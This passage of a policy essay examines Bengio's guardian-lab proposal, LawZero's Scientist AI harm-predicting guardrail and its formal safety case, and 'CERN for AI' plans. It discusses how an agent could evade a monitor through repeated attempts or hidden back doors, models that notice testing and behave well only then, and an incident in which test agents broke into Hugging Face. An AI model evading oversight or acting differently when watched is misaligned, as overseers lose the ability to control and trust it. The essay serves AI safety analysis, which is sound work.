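The labs would share their defensive methods and any advances in capability with one another but keep them from outsiders, because attackers who could read about a defence could design around it. Bengio expects the makers of rogue AI to rely on the latest published research, so secrecy would also give the labs a lead. That expectation looks weaker since July 2026, when agents from OpenAI's own testing environment broke into Hugging Face. A rogue AI that escapes from a frontier company may start with that company's unpublished methods.

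The labs might also start an arms race, so their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. Economic dominance may be hard to tell from ordinary competition. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, argues that countries other than the United States and China should pool their resources and build competitive frontier models. Its goal is to end their dependence on the two leaders, which is more modest than dominance, but the effect on a company that lost customers to such a project might be the same.

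Labs that are free to choose their own research might also neglect safety or stop sharing. Bengio proposes an umbrella organisation to coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool compute and some funding. It would work with a global institution such as the United Nations, partly to keep a few rich countries from holding all the power. No such organisation exists yet. The international network described in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) connects government institutes that study AI safety, not labs that build guardian AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose first report Bengio co-chaired, gives governments evidence for their decisions, according to Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

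### Regulators, armed forces and company safety teams

Suppose a computer worm that uses AI to adapt is spreading through hospitals in a dozen countries, and nobody knows who released it. A guardian lab would have to build a defence and get it to the hospitals, including those in countries that had never paid for the lab. A regulator would demand records from developers and might punish one, but it would not build the defence. A company's safety team would find out whether its own model was responsible and fix it if so, under executives who also have products to sell. A military AI programme would protect its own forces first, and might keep the weakness the worm exploited secret to use against an enemy.

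The lab would depend on the others for much of this. It could not compel a developer to hand over records, and it would need governments to install its defences.

### One lab makes a breakthrough

Suppose the network has five laboratories in five democracies. While looking for a better way to predict whether an action will cause harm, one of them finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. Defensive research could easily produce such a discovery. Bengio (2024) acknowledges in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that predicting harm better requires advances in capability, and that sharing these advances worldwide would increase the risks.

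The other four labs learn of the method but the public does not, and it is less clear what the security services learn. Bengio wanted the labs to share classified research only within the network, but also to work closely with members' national security agencies, which would help identify threats and deploy defences. An agency that deploys a defence will learn something about how it works. If it then asks for the training method too, the lab's director will need a written rule that permits a refusal, because the same government helps fund the lab.

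All five labs may use the method to build better guardians. Bengio also wants them to share safe and beneficial applications, for example in medicine, with universities and companies. The labs could publish the design of a new drug without revealing how they trained the model that found it. The training method is harder to share, because it would be as useful for planning a cyberattack as for finding a drug. Bengio does not say who would decide what to share, though the umbrella organisation is the obvious candidate. For a similar joint project, Ho and colleagues suggested publishing safety findings and licensing commercially valuable advances to member states at an affordable price. This would give governments more reason to join, but it would also give their industries an advantage over those in non-member states, which comes close to what Bengio's rules forbid.

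If an authoritarian took power in one of the five countries, the new ruler would control the police, the data centre and the staff's passports. The ruler would also get the work of all five labs, because they share it. Bengio's safeguard is that the other four labs would have the same methods, so the ruler would have no lead over them. If the labs had kept their discoveries to themselves, the ruler would have got fewer of them, but might have got one that nobody else had.

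This safeguard works better against some dangers than others. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, distinguishes the concentration of power among strong actors from destructive chaos caused by weak ones. Four equally capable labs could help their countries resist a ruler bent on conquest, but they might not be able to contain an engineered virus after its release and could do little for the ruler's own citizens.

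Engineers might be able to add a lock. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. In the five-member network, four would have to agree. A fallen member could not unlock the joint model alone, though its researchers would still know how to train another. But any two members could also stop the other three from unlocking the guardian during an attack.

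### Objections

Bengio accepts that a guardian strong enough to defeat a rogue AI could do as much damage as the rogue. He wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to build AI that was guaranteed to be safe, and that even slight misalignment could lead a system to resist being switched off. Testing a guardian first is only a partial answer, because models increasingly notice when people are studying them, according to a 2026 report led by Bengio and described in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

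His main reply is that a guardian that went rogue would face several others at least as capable. This works only if the guardians don't all fail in the same way. Five labs that share their methods could build five guardians with the same hidden flaw, so the labs would have to share enough to keep their guardians similarly capable, but differ enough that the guardians don't fail together. Another option is to build a guardian that pursues no goals of its own, as LawZero hopes to do with Scientist AI.

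Secrecy also makes the labs less accountable. *Taking control* (2023), which supports the MAGIC plan, says strict secrecy at MAGIC would involve closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and tight limits on access. Voters could not tell whether a lab run this way had kept to its mission, and outside scientists could not find its mistakes. Bengio suggested audits against safety rules set by the participating governments and the international community, and he later wanted civil society and independent academics to take part in oversight. Auditors with clearances would help, but the public would have to trust them on much of what they found. The labs could reduce the problem by publishing their accidents, their total use of compute and the results of their audits, none of which need reveal how a defence works. Bengio would also keep a separate programme of safety research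 open to everyone.

More labs give thieves more targets. If, for illustration, each lab independently had a 2% chance of a serious theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be about 18% for a single lab and 64% for five. A thief who got into the least secure of the five would get the work of all of them. Forethought expects security to be harder with more countries involved. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends careful limits on membership and strong information security for any joint safety project, because such a project could spread technology that is useful for attack as well as defence. The network could confine its most dangerous discoveries to two or three labs, but the others would then be less able to resist a fallen member.

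Rivals may not believe that the network is defensive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising AI developments could make war between great powers more likely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers that states that feared another country's national AI project might race, cutting corners on safety, or threaten conflict. A club of democracies with a secret AI programme could provoke the same fear in China. A guardian might look like an attacker if it disabled a rogue AI on Chinese servers. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, a simulated White House meeting about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants needed above all to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

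Bengio wanted talks with China to come first, including a commitment by both sides not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that Chinese and Western scientists have jointly described AI safety in those terms, and the network could share some of its safety methods with every country. But a ban on seeking dominance reassures only those who can check that the labs obey it, and the labs' secrecy makes checking difficult. Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty.

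The United States might not join the network, or its partners might not want it to. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy experts who met in Ottawa in 2026 privately feared the United States was not acting in good faith on AI safety. China might find a network without the United States less threatening. But Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, and the remaining members would need a lot of compute to keep their guardians close in capability to the systems they are supposed to stop.

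## LawZero and its Scientist AI

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is the closest existing equivalent to one of the guardian labs he proposed in 2023. It is a single laboratory, not a network, and it has not yet demonstrated a working guardian. Its design, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, which would address the worry that a defensive AI could itself go rogue, provided LawZero can build it and the people who run agents will use it.

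### History and funding

LawZero began inside Mila, which is still its operating partner. When it launched on 3 June, it had more than 15 researchers, according to LawZero (2025), and donations from the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Logic put the initial funding at a reported US$30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. In August, the Gates Foundation added a grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025).

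LawZero established a board of directors in January 2026 to oversee strategy and keep the organisation to its mission, alongside a Global Advisory Council whose first member was Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. The directors include Sir John Rose, who used to run Rolls-Royce, and two insiders: Valérie Pisano, the head of LawZero's operating partner, Mila, and Bengio, LawZero's co-president.

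In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero, which called them essential for training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). NVIDIA has also invested in Anthropic, whose agents LawZero hopes to check.

Much larger sums came from governments. The Canadian government promised its support before LawZero could say how much it wanted, The Logic reports. In September, Canada committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). Together, these commitments make up the "up to C$300 million" that LawZero announced. LawZero will use the money to open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, Riehl reports. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so the two governments committed the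 money on the basis of a design and the people behind it.

### How Scientist AI would work

Developers train most of today's language models in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in human writing, and then trainers reward it for the answers and actions they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that either stage can give a model goals that nobody chose. Imitating people may pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and a system that pursues rewards may try to take control of their source. Scientist AI would learn to explain what people write and do instead of copying it.

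The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could account for the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a later version in more detail. It works in four steps:

1. Software labels the training data to separate facts from claims. If a drug company's website says that a pill is safe, the data will say that the company wrote this on a certain date. Only such things as direct measurements, completed computations and proofs go in as facts.
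2. A component called the Explainer suggests statements that might account for a record. One of them must be the claim itself, that the pill is safe. Another might be that the company hid a failed trial.
3. The Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is, and how likely the answer to a question would be if that explanation were true. The system averages over the explanations to get a single probability.
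4. A guardrail compares the estimated probability of harm with a threshold, and lets the action through or blocks it.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given some starting assumptions and all the evidence. Bengio and his co-authors call a predictor honest if it reports its best estimate of this probability and nothing else influences the answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the evidence is poor or the starting assumptions are bad.

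Suppose that a hospital's scheduling agent proposes to delete an old folder of scans to free up space. The Explainer suggests two possibilities. There is a 95% chance that the folder is a duplicate, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of harming a patient. There is a 5% chance that it is the only copy, in which case the risk is 60%. If *z* stands for an explanation, the rule for combining them is

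P(harm) = Σ P(*z*) × P(harm | *z*),

where Σ means adding up over all the explanations. Here that gives 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 3.1%. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% would block the deletion. A system that considered only the likeliest explanation would have put the risk at 0.1% and let it through.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) considers combining the explanations more cautiously, by using the highest probability of harm that any candidate theory predicts. In the hospital example, that would be 60%. If the correct theory is among the candidates, the true risk can't be higher than this figure, whereas an average doesn't give that guarantee. The drawback is that one alarming theory is enough to stop an action. The paper ends with open problems that researchers would have to solve before building a practical guardrail.

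The 2026 version also blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the estimated risk by more than a set amount. This keeps the guardrail from blocking every answer when a patient is already in danger. The rule assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, but an agent that controls a ventilator, for example, can kill by doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some situations need a different rule.

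### A million actions

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate guardrail can block far more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose agents at a large company propose 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful actions, misses one, and blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one block in a hundred is justified. At five minutes per block, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all.

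A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The table compares the guardrail above with two more permissive settings. The rates are invented, because LawZero has not published any. The last column is for an agent that needs 200 harmless actions to finish a task, assuming that false alarms occur independently.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Harmful actions missed | False alarms per million actions | Tasks interrupted at least once |
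|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 87% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 18% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 30 | about 100 | 2% |

Few customers would pay for an agent that stopped partway through seven out of eight tasks. Many would accept the option in the bottom row, but it misses 30 out of 100 harmful actions.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the loss if the harm happens and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is worth it when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. For small probabilities, this is roughly when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If a false alarm costs $10 and the harm would cost $10,000, the guardrail should block any action with a risk above one in a thousand. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the threshold falls to one in a billion. No predictor has a long enough record to show that it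 can distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, so the guardrail is harder to set for the catastrophes that led Bengio to propose it than for ordinary accidents.

An operator can reduce false alarms by checking fewer actions. If all 100 harmful actions are among 10,000 that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the guardrail can skip the other 990,000. It would still catch 99 of the harmful actions, with only 99 false alarms. This depends on knowing in advance which kinds of action are dangerous, and an agent could carry out a harmful plan through steps that look reversible.

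Checking also takes computing power. With ten explanations, the system has to estimate the probability of each one and the probability of harm under each, which makes 20 estimates for a single action. Customers would pay more and wait longer, which is another reason to save the full procedure for risky actions and use the Predictor's quick, direct estimate for the rest.

### The formal safety case

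In the summer of 2026, Bengio and colleagues published an argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a particular harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with giving no answers. The designers have to specify the harm, which might be the system escaping human oversight or one actor gaining too much power.

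Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the ideal. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same loss. Two quantities then matter:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts.
- *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share.

By the theorem, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor, at any point in training, is at most *C* × *R*. This is because the dangerous share is at most *C* × *R* in every band, and therefore across all the bands together. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such Predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the risk would be at most one in a million.

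Everything therefore depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The argument that *C* is small relies on a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, under which nobody may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. LawZero could not, for example, try two versions with customers and keep the one that led to better results. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for producing some effects rather than others. Training could therefore make dangerous Predictors more common only by accident.

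Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. Suppose the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in all, and that 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is a decimal point followed by 19,999 zeros and a one.

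Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that underrated the harm of flattery could pass all 10,000 replies because of one flaw, and such a flaw might be common. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration and point out that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the relevant mistakes hardly affect the loss. The assumption that they are rare is the weakest part of the safety case, which is better at ruling out a Predictor that would need an elaborate deception than one with a simple blind spot.

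Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could train many models and search for dangerous ones with a similar loss. If they found a lot of them, they would refute the claim that *R* is small, but if they found none, the claim might still be false. The safety case also leaves out several things that a working guardrail would need:

- An algorithm for labelling the data. The paper lists what the labels must achieve, but not how to produce them.
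- Protection from honest mistakes. A Predictor with too little data or compute might miss a danger without any hidden goal.
- Protection from misuse and from attackers who craft questions to mislead it.
- A proof that covers complete agents built around the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact.

Another gap is that small risks can add up. Suppose that each of 100 actions multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.05, which is below the threshold. A guardrail that judges each action separately would allow them all, though together they multiply the odds by about 130. Bengio and colleagues say designers must check for this in each use, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget that its actions use up.

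A simpler result does not rely on the claims about *C* and *R*. With enough compute, the Predictor should come so close to the ideal that if a guardrail based on the ideal is safe, the real one is too. The 2025 paper similarly predicted that Scientist AI would become safer as its computing power grew, whereas current systems seem to become more prone to deception. However, no finite amount of compute guarantees that a model is close enough to the ideal, and nobody has published a test of the prediction on a trained Scientist AI.

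### Experiments so far

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experiment among its papers, which tested whether models could detect interference with their internal signals rather than whether a guardrail worked. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues took existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and either switched off some of their internal signals or added random noise while they processed a chosen sentence. The researchers then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing some examples, they could also learn to tell which kind of disturbance it was.

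Developers sometimes switch off signals during training to make a model more reliable. A model that notices this might be able to tell training from ordinary use, and could then behave well only during training. The experiment supports LawZero's worries about current models, but it gives no evidence that Scientist AI would be any better.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), an independent test closer to the design, examined whether ordinary frontier models already have the consistency that LawZero wants to train into the Predictor. Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, he asked each model for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible explanation, and the probability of the event under each explanation. If a model is consistent, combining the last two sets of answers with the formula above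 gives the first answer. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

The best models' direct answers were already close to their combined ones, differing on average by 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had substantial inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) per answer, and DeepSeek used 16,900.

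Within every model, less consistent answers tended to be further from the truth. When the inconsistency was large, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as big as when it was small. This helps LawZero because a guardrail could treat inconsistency as a warning sign and pass the decision to a person, even when nobody knew the right answer.

It also raises the standard that Scientist AI has to meet. If a company's ordinary model is nearly consistent without special training, LawZero must show that its method adds something else, such as honesty when a model might gain from lying. Consistency does not guarantee honesty, since a liar can tell a consistent story. Potash also chose questions whose true answers lay between 10% and 90%, because consistency is too easy near 0% or 100%. His results therefore provide little evidence about risks of one in a thousand or one in a billion, which would be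 many of the risks a guardrail would have to assess.

The most useful experiment would be to give the same agent the same tasks under the supervision of Scientist AI and of an ordinary frontier model, and measure how many harmful actions each supervisor caught and how many harmless ones it blocked. LawZero has not published such a comparison, or any catch rate or false-alarm rate for Scientist AI.

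### An agent that outthinks its guardrail

A guardrail can estimate the harm of a plan only if it understands the plan. An agent that is better at programming than the Predictor could hide a back door in 50,000 lines of code, and the Predictor might miss it. This suggests the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it monitors.

That may be too strict. Checking a solution is often easier than inventing it, as when someone follows a proof they could not have found. The guardrail could also require an explanation of each part of the code and block whatever it did not understand. An honest Predictor would be uncertain about a strange plan, which would raise the estimated risk. But if the agent is much more capable, nearly everything it does may look strange, and the guardrail would block so much useful work that its owner would be tempted to switch it off.

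Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. A guardrail that catches 99% of ordinary mistakes may catch a smaller share when an agent is looking for mistakes it will miss. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of getting through, an agent that made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator could shut an agent down after its third blocked action, but with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a harmless agent would also be shut down after about 300 actions on average.

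Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI could in principle match the predictive ability of an ordinary language model trained on the same data with the same compute, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a guardrail for frontier agents might need as much compute as a frontier model. LawZero has much less funding than the companies it would have to keep up with.

### Whether a predictor could acquire goals

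A Predictor that has learned to model people, companies and other AI systems has also learned a lot about how to get things done. Critics worry that it might develop a goal of its own, perhaps because pursuing one happened to improve its predictions. It could then give accurate answers nearly all the time but misleading ones when it mattered.

LawZero's main reply is consequence invariance, since a system that is never rewarded for changing the world is less likely to learn to do so. The Predictor would also have no memory between questions, which would make a long plan harder to carry out. It would have to state its explanations in ordinary language, so people could inspect them. If an explanation did not support the answer, the probabilities would be inconsistent and training would penalise the inconsistency.

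However, it is hard to know whether a model reports what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why rewarding true answers may not produce an honest model. An answer is honest if it matches the model's best guess, even if that guess is false. If a model wrongly believes a chemical is harmless, the honest answer is "harmless", but the trainers will reward "toxic". A model can therefore earn rewards by predicting what the trainers will accept, and it might keep doing so when the trainers are wrong.

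Scientist AI would be less exposed to this than a chatbot, because it learns to fit a fixed body of evidence rather than to please people. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a model may contain knowledge it can't express in words, and that a hidden goal could persist there. They argue that such a goal would do harm only through many coordinated mistakes, which they expect to be rare. So this defence also depends on *R* being small.

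A predictor can also influence events without any goal. Suppose a system is asked how likely a bank is to fail this week. If it publishes a probability of 5%, customers leave their money where it is. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw it and the bank collapses. Either forecast would be nearly right, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect. In the 2026 version, the software around the Predictor would choose between such forecasts by written rules that auditors could check, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm, which leaves a consequential choice to whoever writes the rules.

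A person could also add the goals. A short program could query the Predictor to find which of 1,000 possible actions is most likely to make the program's owner rich, carry out that action and repeat. The program and the Predictor together would be an agent, even though the Predictor had no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the safety case does not rule this out. A capable Scientist AI would therefore need the same protection from theft as any other powerful model, and LawZero could not safely publish its weights just because it was non-agentic.

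### Who would install it

If two companies offer equally capable agents and one keeps stopping to ask permission, most customers will choose the other. Customers benefit from the speed themselves, whereas much of the harm that a guardrail prevents would fall on strangers. This is the externality problem again, and LawZero's non-profit status does not solve it. LawZero can build a guardrail without worrying about sales, but the guardrail protects people only if somebody uses it.

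A hospital or bank that is liable for what its AI agents do might accept a few false alarms from a system that supervises them in exchange for fewer lawsuits, particularly if an insurer charged less for supervised agents. According to Be Giant, LawZero wants to give control to the people who use and deploy AI and names Claude and Gemini among the systems that Scientist AI could monitor. A bank could check an agent's payments before the bank's own computers carried them out, without needing permission from Anthropic or Google. Checking would be harder if the agent ran on the developer's servers and took many of its actions there.

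Bengio's 2025 paper proposes another answer, which is to make Scientist AI useful for more than supervision. It could help researchers form hypotheses, design experiments and safely build more capable AI. A company that used it for drug discovery might be more willing to use it as a guardrail too. Neither use has published results yet that could attract a buyer.

The hardest cases are those where the developer has to agree to the guardrail. OpenAI could have put one between the internet and its agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a government with the power to do so could have required one, but no customer could have added it. Such a requirement would need evidence that the guardrail worked, so LawZero's lack of test results is a political problem as well as a scientific one.

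Even a legal requirement would not make everyone use a guardrail. A criminal, or a state that ignores the rules, can download an open-weight model and run it without one. A guardrail supervises only the agents whose operators have connected it, whereas the guardian AI that Bengio described in 2023 would defend people against a rogue AI no matter who was running it. To defend a hospital against somebody else's agent, LawZero would have to use Scientist AI for a different job, such as finding weaknesses in the hospital's software before an attacker does.

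## Laboratories and AI projects shared by several governments

Canada and Germany have promised LawZero most of its money, but neither owns it. Several governments could take the more ambitious step of founding a laboratory and running it together. Advocates usually call this a "CERN for AI", but they use the name for very different institutions, from a safety laboratory that never trains a frontier model to a single project that takes over frontier development from companies.

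### What made CERN work

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators that no European country could have afforded alone. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, when the continent was losing many of its best physicists to the United States. Physicists there later confirmed the existence of the Higgs boson, and the World Wide Web began there as a way for them to share information.

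Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, credit six features for this record:

1. Member countries founded CERN by treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. All its money is public, and no company, single country or body such as the European Commission controls it directly.
3. Each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.
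4. The treaty binds members to substantial funding over the long term, so a project can outlast the politicians who approved it.
5. Its people and machines are in one place.
6. Scientists from all over Europe work there for a while and then take what they have learned home.

CERN's treaty supports several of the other features. It acts as a mission lock, because no single government can change CERN's purpose, and it keeps companies from buying influence with donations.

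An international AI laboratory could copy CERN's treaty more easily than its openness. CERN's founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier AI has far more military uses than particle physics, so governments would treat it as a strategic asset and spies would try to steal it. Although CERN has worked with geopolitical rivals for decades, Belfield thinks a joint frontier AI project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

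### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute, which works on the governance of new technologies, has catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Most versions of the idea are one of these:

- A shared safety laboratory, in which governments pool money to work out how to make AI safe. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that several countries have their own safety institutes but that no single global institution researches or promotes safer AI.
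- Shared compute for science. Baldi, who makes the case for this, considers plans for small groups of universities to share computer centres costing $10 million to $100 million. He thinks these would fall short by a factor of at least 100, and compares the scale he has in mind to CERN's Large Hadron Collider.
- A competitor to American firms, which would build frontier models so that Europe or a wider group of countries did not have to rent them.
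- A merger of all frontier work. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a scientific megaproject that would bring the training of frontier models together in one facility.

A new competitor would add to the number of developers in the race, whereas a merger would take several companies out of it. Shared compute helps safety only if safety researchers get some of it.

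The case for a competitor is mostly about economics and independence. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but training it costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do. Countries that split the training cost therefore each get a whole model for a fraction of the price. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion by 2028. Ten countries splitting that cost equally would pay about $2.1 billion each.

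They argue that a country without its own frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners may cut off the service or copy its data, or use less AI and fall behind. To find staff, they would "call home" researchers working abroad, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago for American companies, so it is a better measure of where researchers were born than of how many would return.

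A country could accept these arguments without caring about safety. Abecassis and colleagues expect hospitals, banks and similar customers to want more reliable AI than they can buy now, and think the partnership they propose could supply it. But the partnership would be under the same pressure to hurry as any other project in the AI race.

### A detailed European plan

In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, included the idea in her guidelines for a new term. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published in 2025. The laboratory's proposed mission is to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up applications that benefit society.

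The Centre would be a joint undertaking, a type of body that the European Union can create for research with industry. An organisation called The Good Lobby compared six existing models for the Centre, including CERN's, and judged this one the best fit. Negotiating a new treaty can take years, while EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. A joint undertaking can also set its own salaries, but it may not use this freedom well. EuroHPC voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring rules, and European auditors found that it had reached only 36 staff in 2023.

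The EU countries and their close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada, would be full members of the Centre, with votes. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and decide strategy, while managers would make the daily decisions. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on training and releasing larger models.

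Research would run in programmes lasting five to seven years, each under a director with wide freedom to hire and award grants. A new director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to experts. The managers would then assign the programme to one of two security tiers. A study of how neural networks reach their answers might go in the lower tier, where universities in several countries could share the work. A cybersecurity programme would probably go in the upper tier, with an in-house team at a secure site, because attackers could use its discoveries.

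The laboratory's rules for releasing a model would also depend on how dangerous the model is. The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models. It would license riskier ones to approved companies, which would pay towards the research. It would keep the most dangerous on its own machines and let customers use them only through an online service. This approach would share less than a lab that promises openness and more than a secretive guardian lab, but it requires someone to judge a model's danger correctly before its first release.

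The Centre put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. *EU needs a CERN moment* compares this to a third of the seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. The money would come from the EU, member countries and companies, with some income from licences and renting out spare computers. A particle accelerator can run for decades, but AI chips last only about four years on average, so members would face another large bill soon after the first.

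The plan lacks several features of CERN that Hoos and Irgens consider essential. It rests on EU law instead of its own treaty. It accepts private money, though it gives companies only an advisory role. Its board has political delegates but no scientific ones, because the Centre expects politicians to seek influence anyway and prefers that they do it openly. Much of the research would take place away from the central site.

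The bigger doubt is whether the laboratory would put safety first. The Centre wants it to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one", and would reserve at least 25% of its resources for fundamental research on making AI reliable and understandable. At the proposed budget, that is €7.5 billion or more over three years, nearly 40 times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. But the rest could go to larger models, new products and hardware. A joint undertaking may also share profits among its members if its board agrees. To meet the definition used here, the laboratory would need founding rules that put safety ahead of competitiveness and prohibit profit-sharing.

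### What the European Commission has funded

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission's programmes since then have mainly provided computers and research grants:

- AI Factories give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission capped the computing investment in each at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of NVIDIA's advanced chips.
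- AI Gigafactories are much larger data centres. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them to provide more than 100,000 chips each by 2027.
- AI for Science is largely a set of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe.

The Commission described some of these programmes as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens reply that it has used the name for something different, since none of the programmes follows the CERN model. They have an interest in the matter, because their confederation's member laboratories would be natural partners for a real CERN for AI, but their claim is easy to check. A collection of data centres has no common research mission and no council of member states that could order a dangerous model to be withheld. The Gigafactories could still supply computing power if European governments later founded a shared laboratory.

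### How Intelsat worked

Some proposals go beyond a European laboratory and would have governments build AGI together. CERN is a poor model for that, because AGI would be a commercial product as well as a scientific one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a different precedent, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

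In the early 1960s, the telephone company AT&T was planning a satellite system that would have served mainly rich countries, where most of the calls were. The US government wanted a system that also reached developing countries, partly to win them over during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and by 1969 its network reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

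Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return, they got a share of the profits, free access to the technology and a chance to win contracts. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States about 60% at the start and guaranteed it a majority no matter who joined later.

On 14 kinds of important decision, however, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain questions, such as the budget, the requirement fell to 8.5%. The United States could then overrule the Europeans if Canada, Japan and Australia all supported it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

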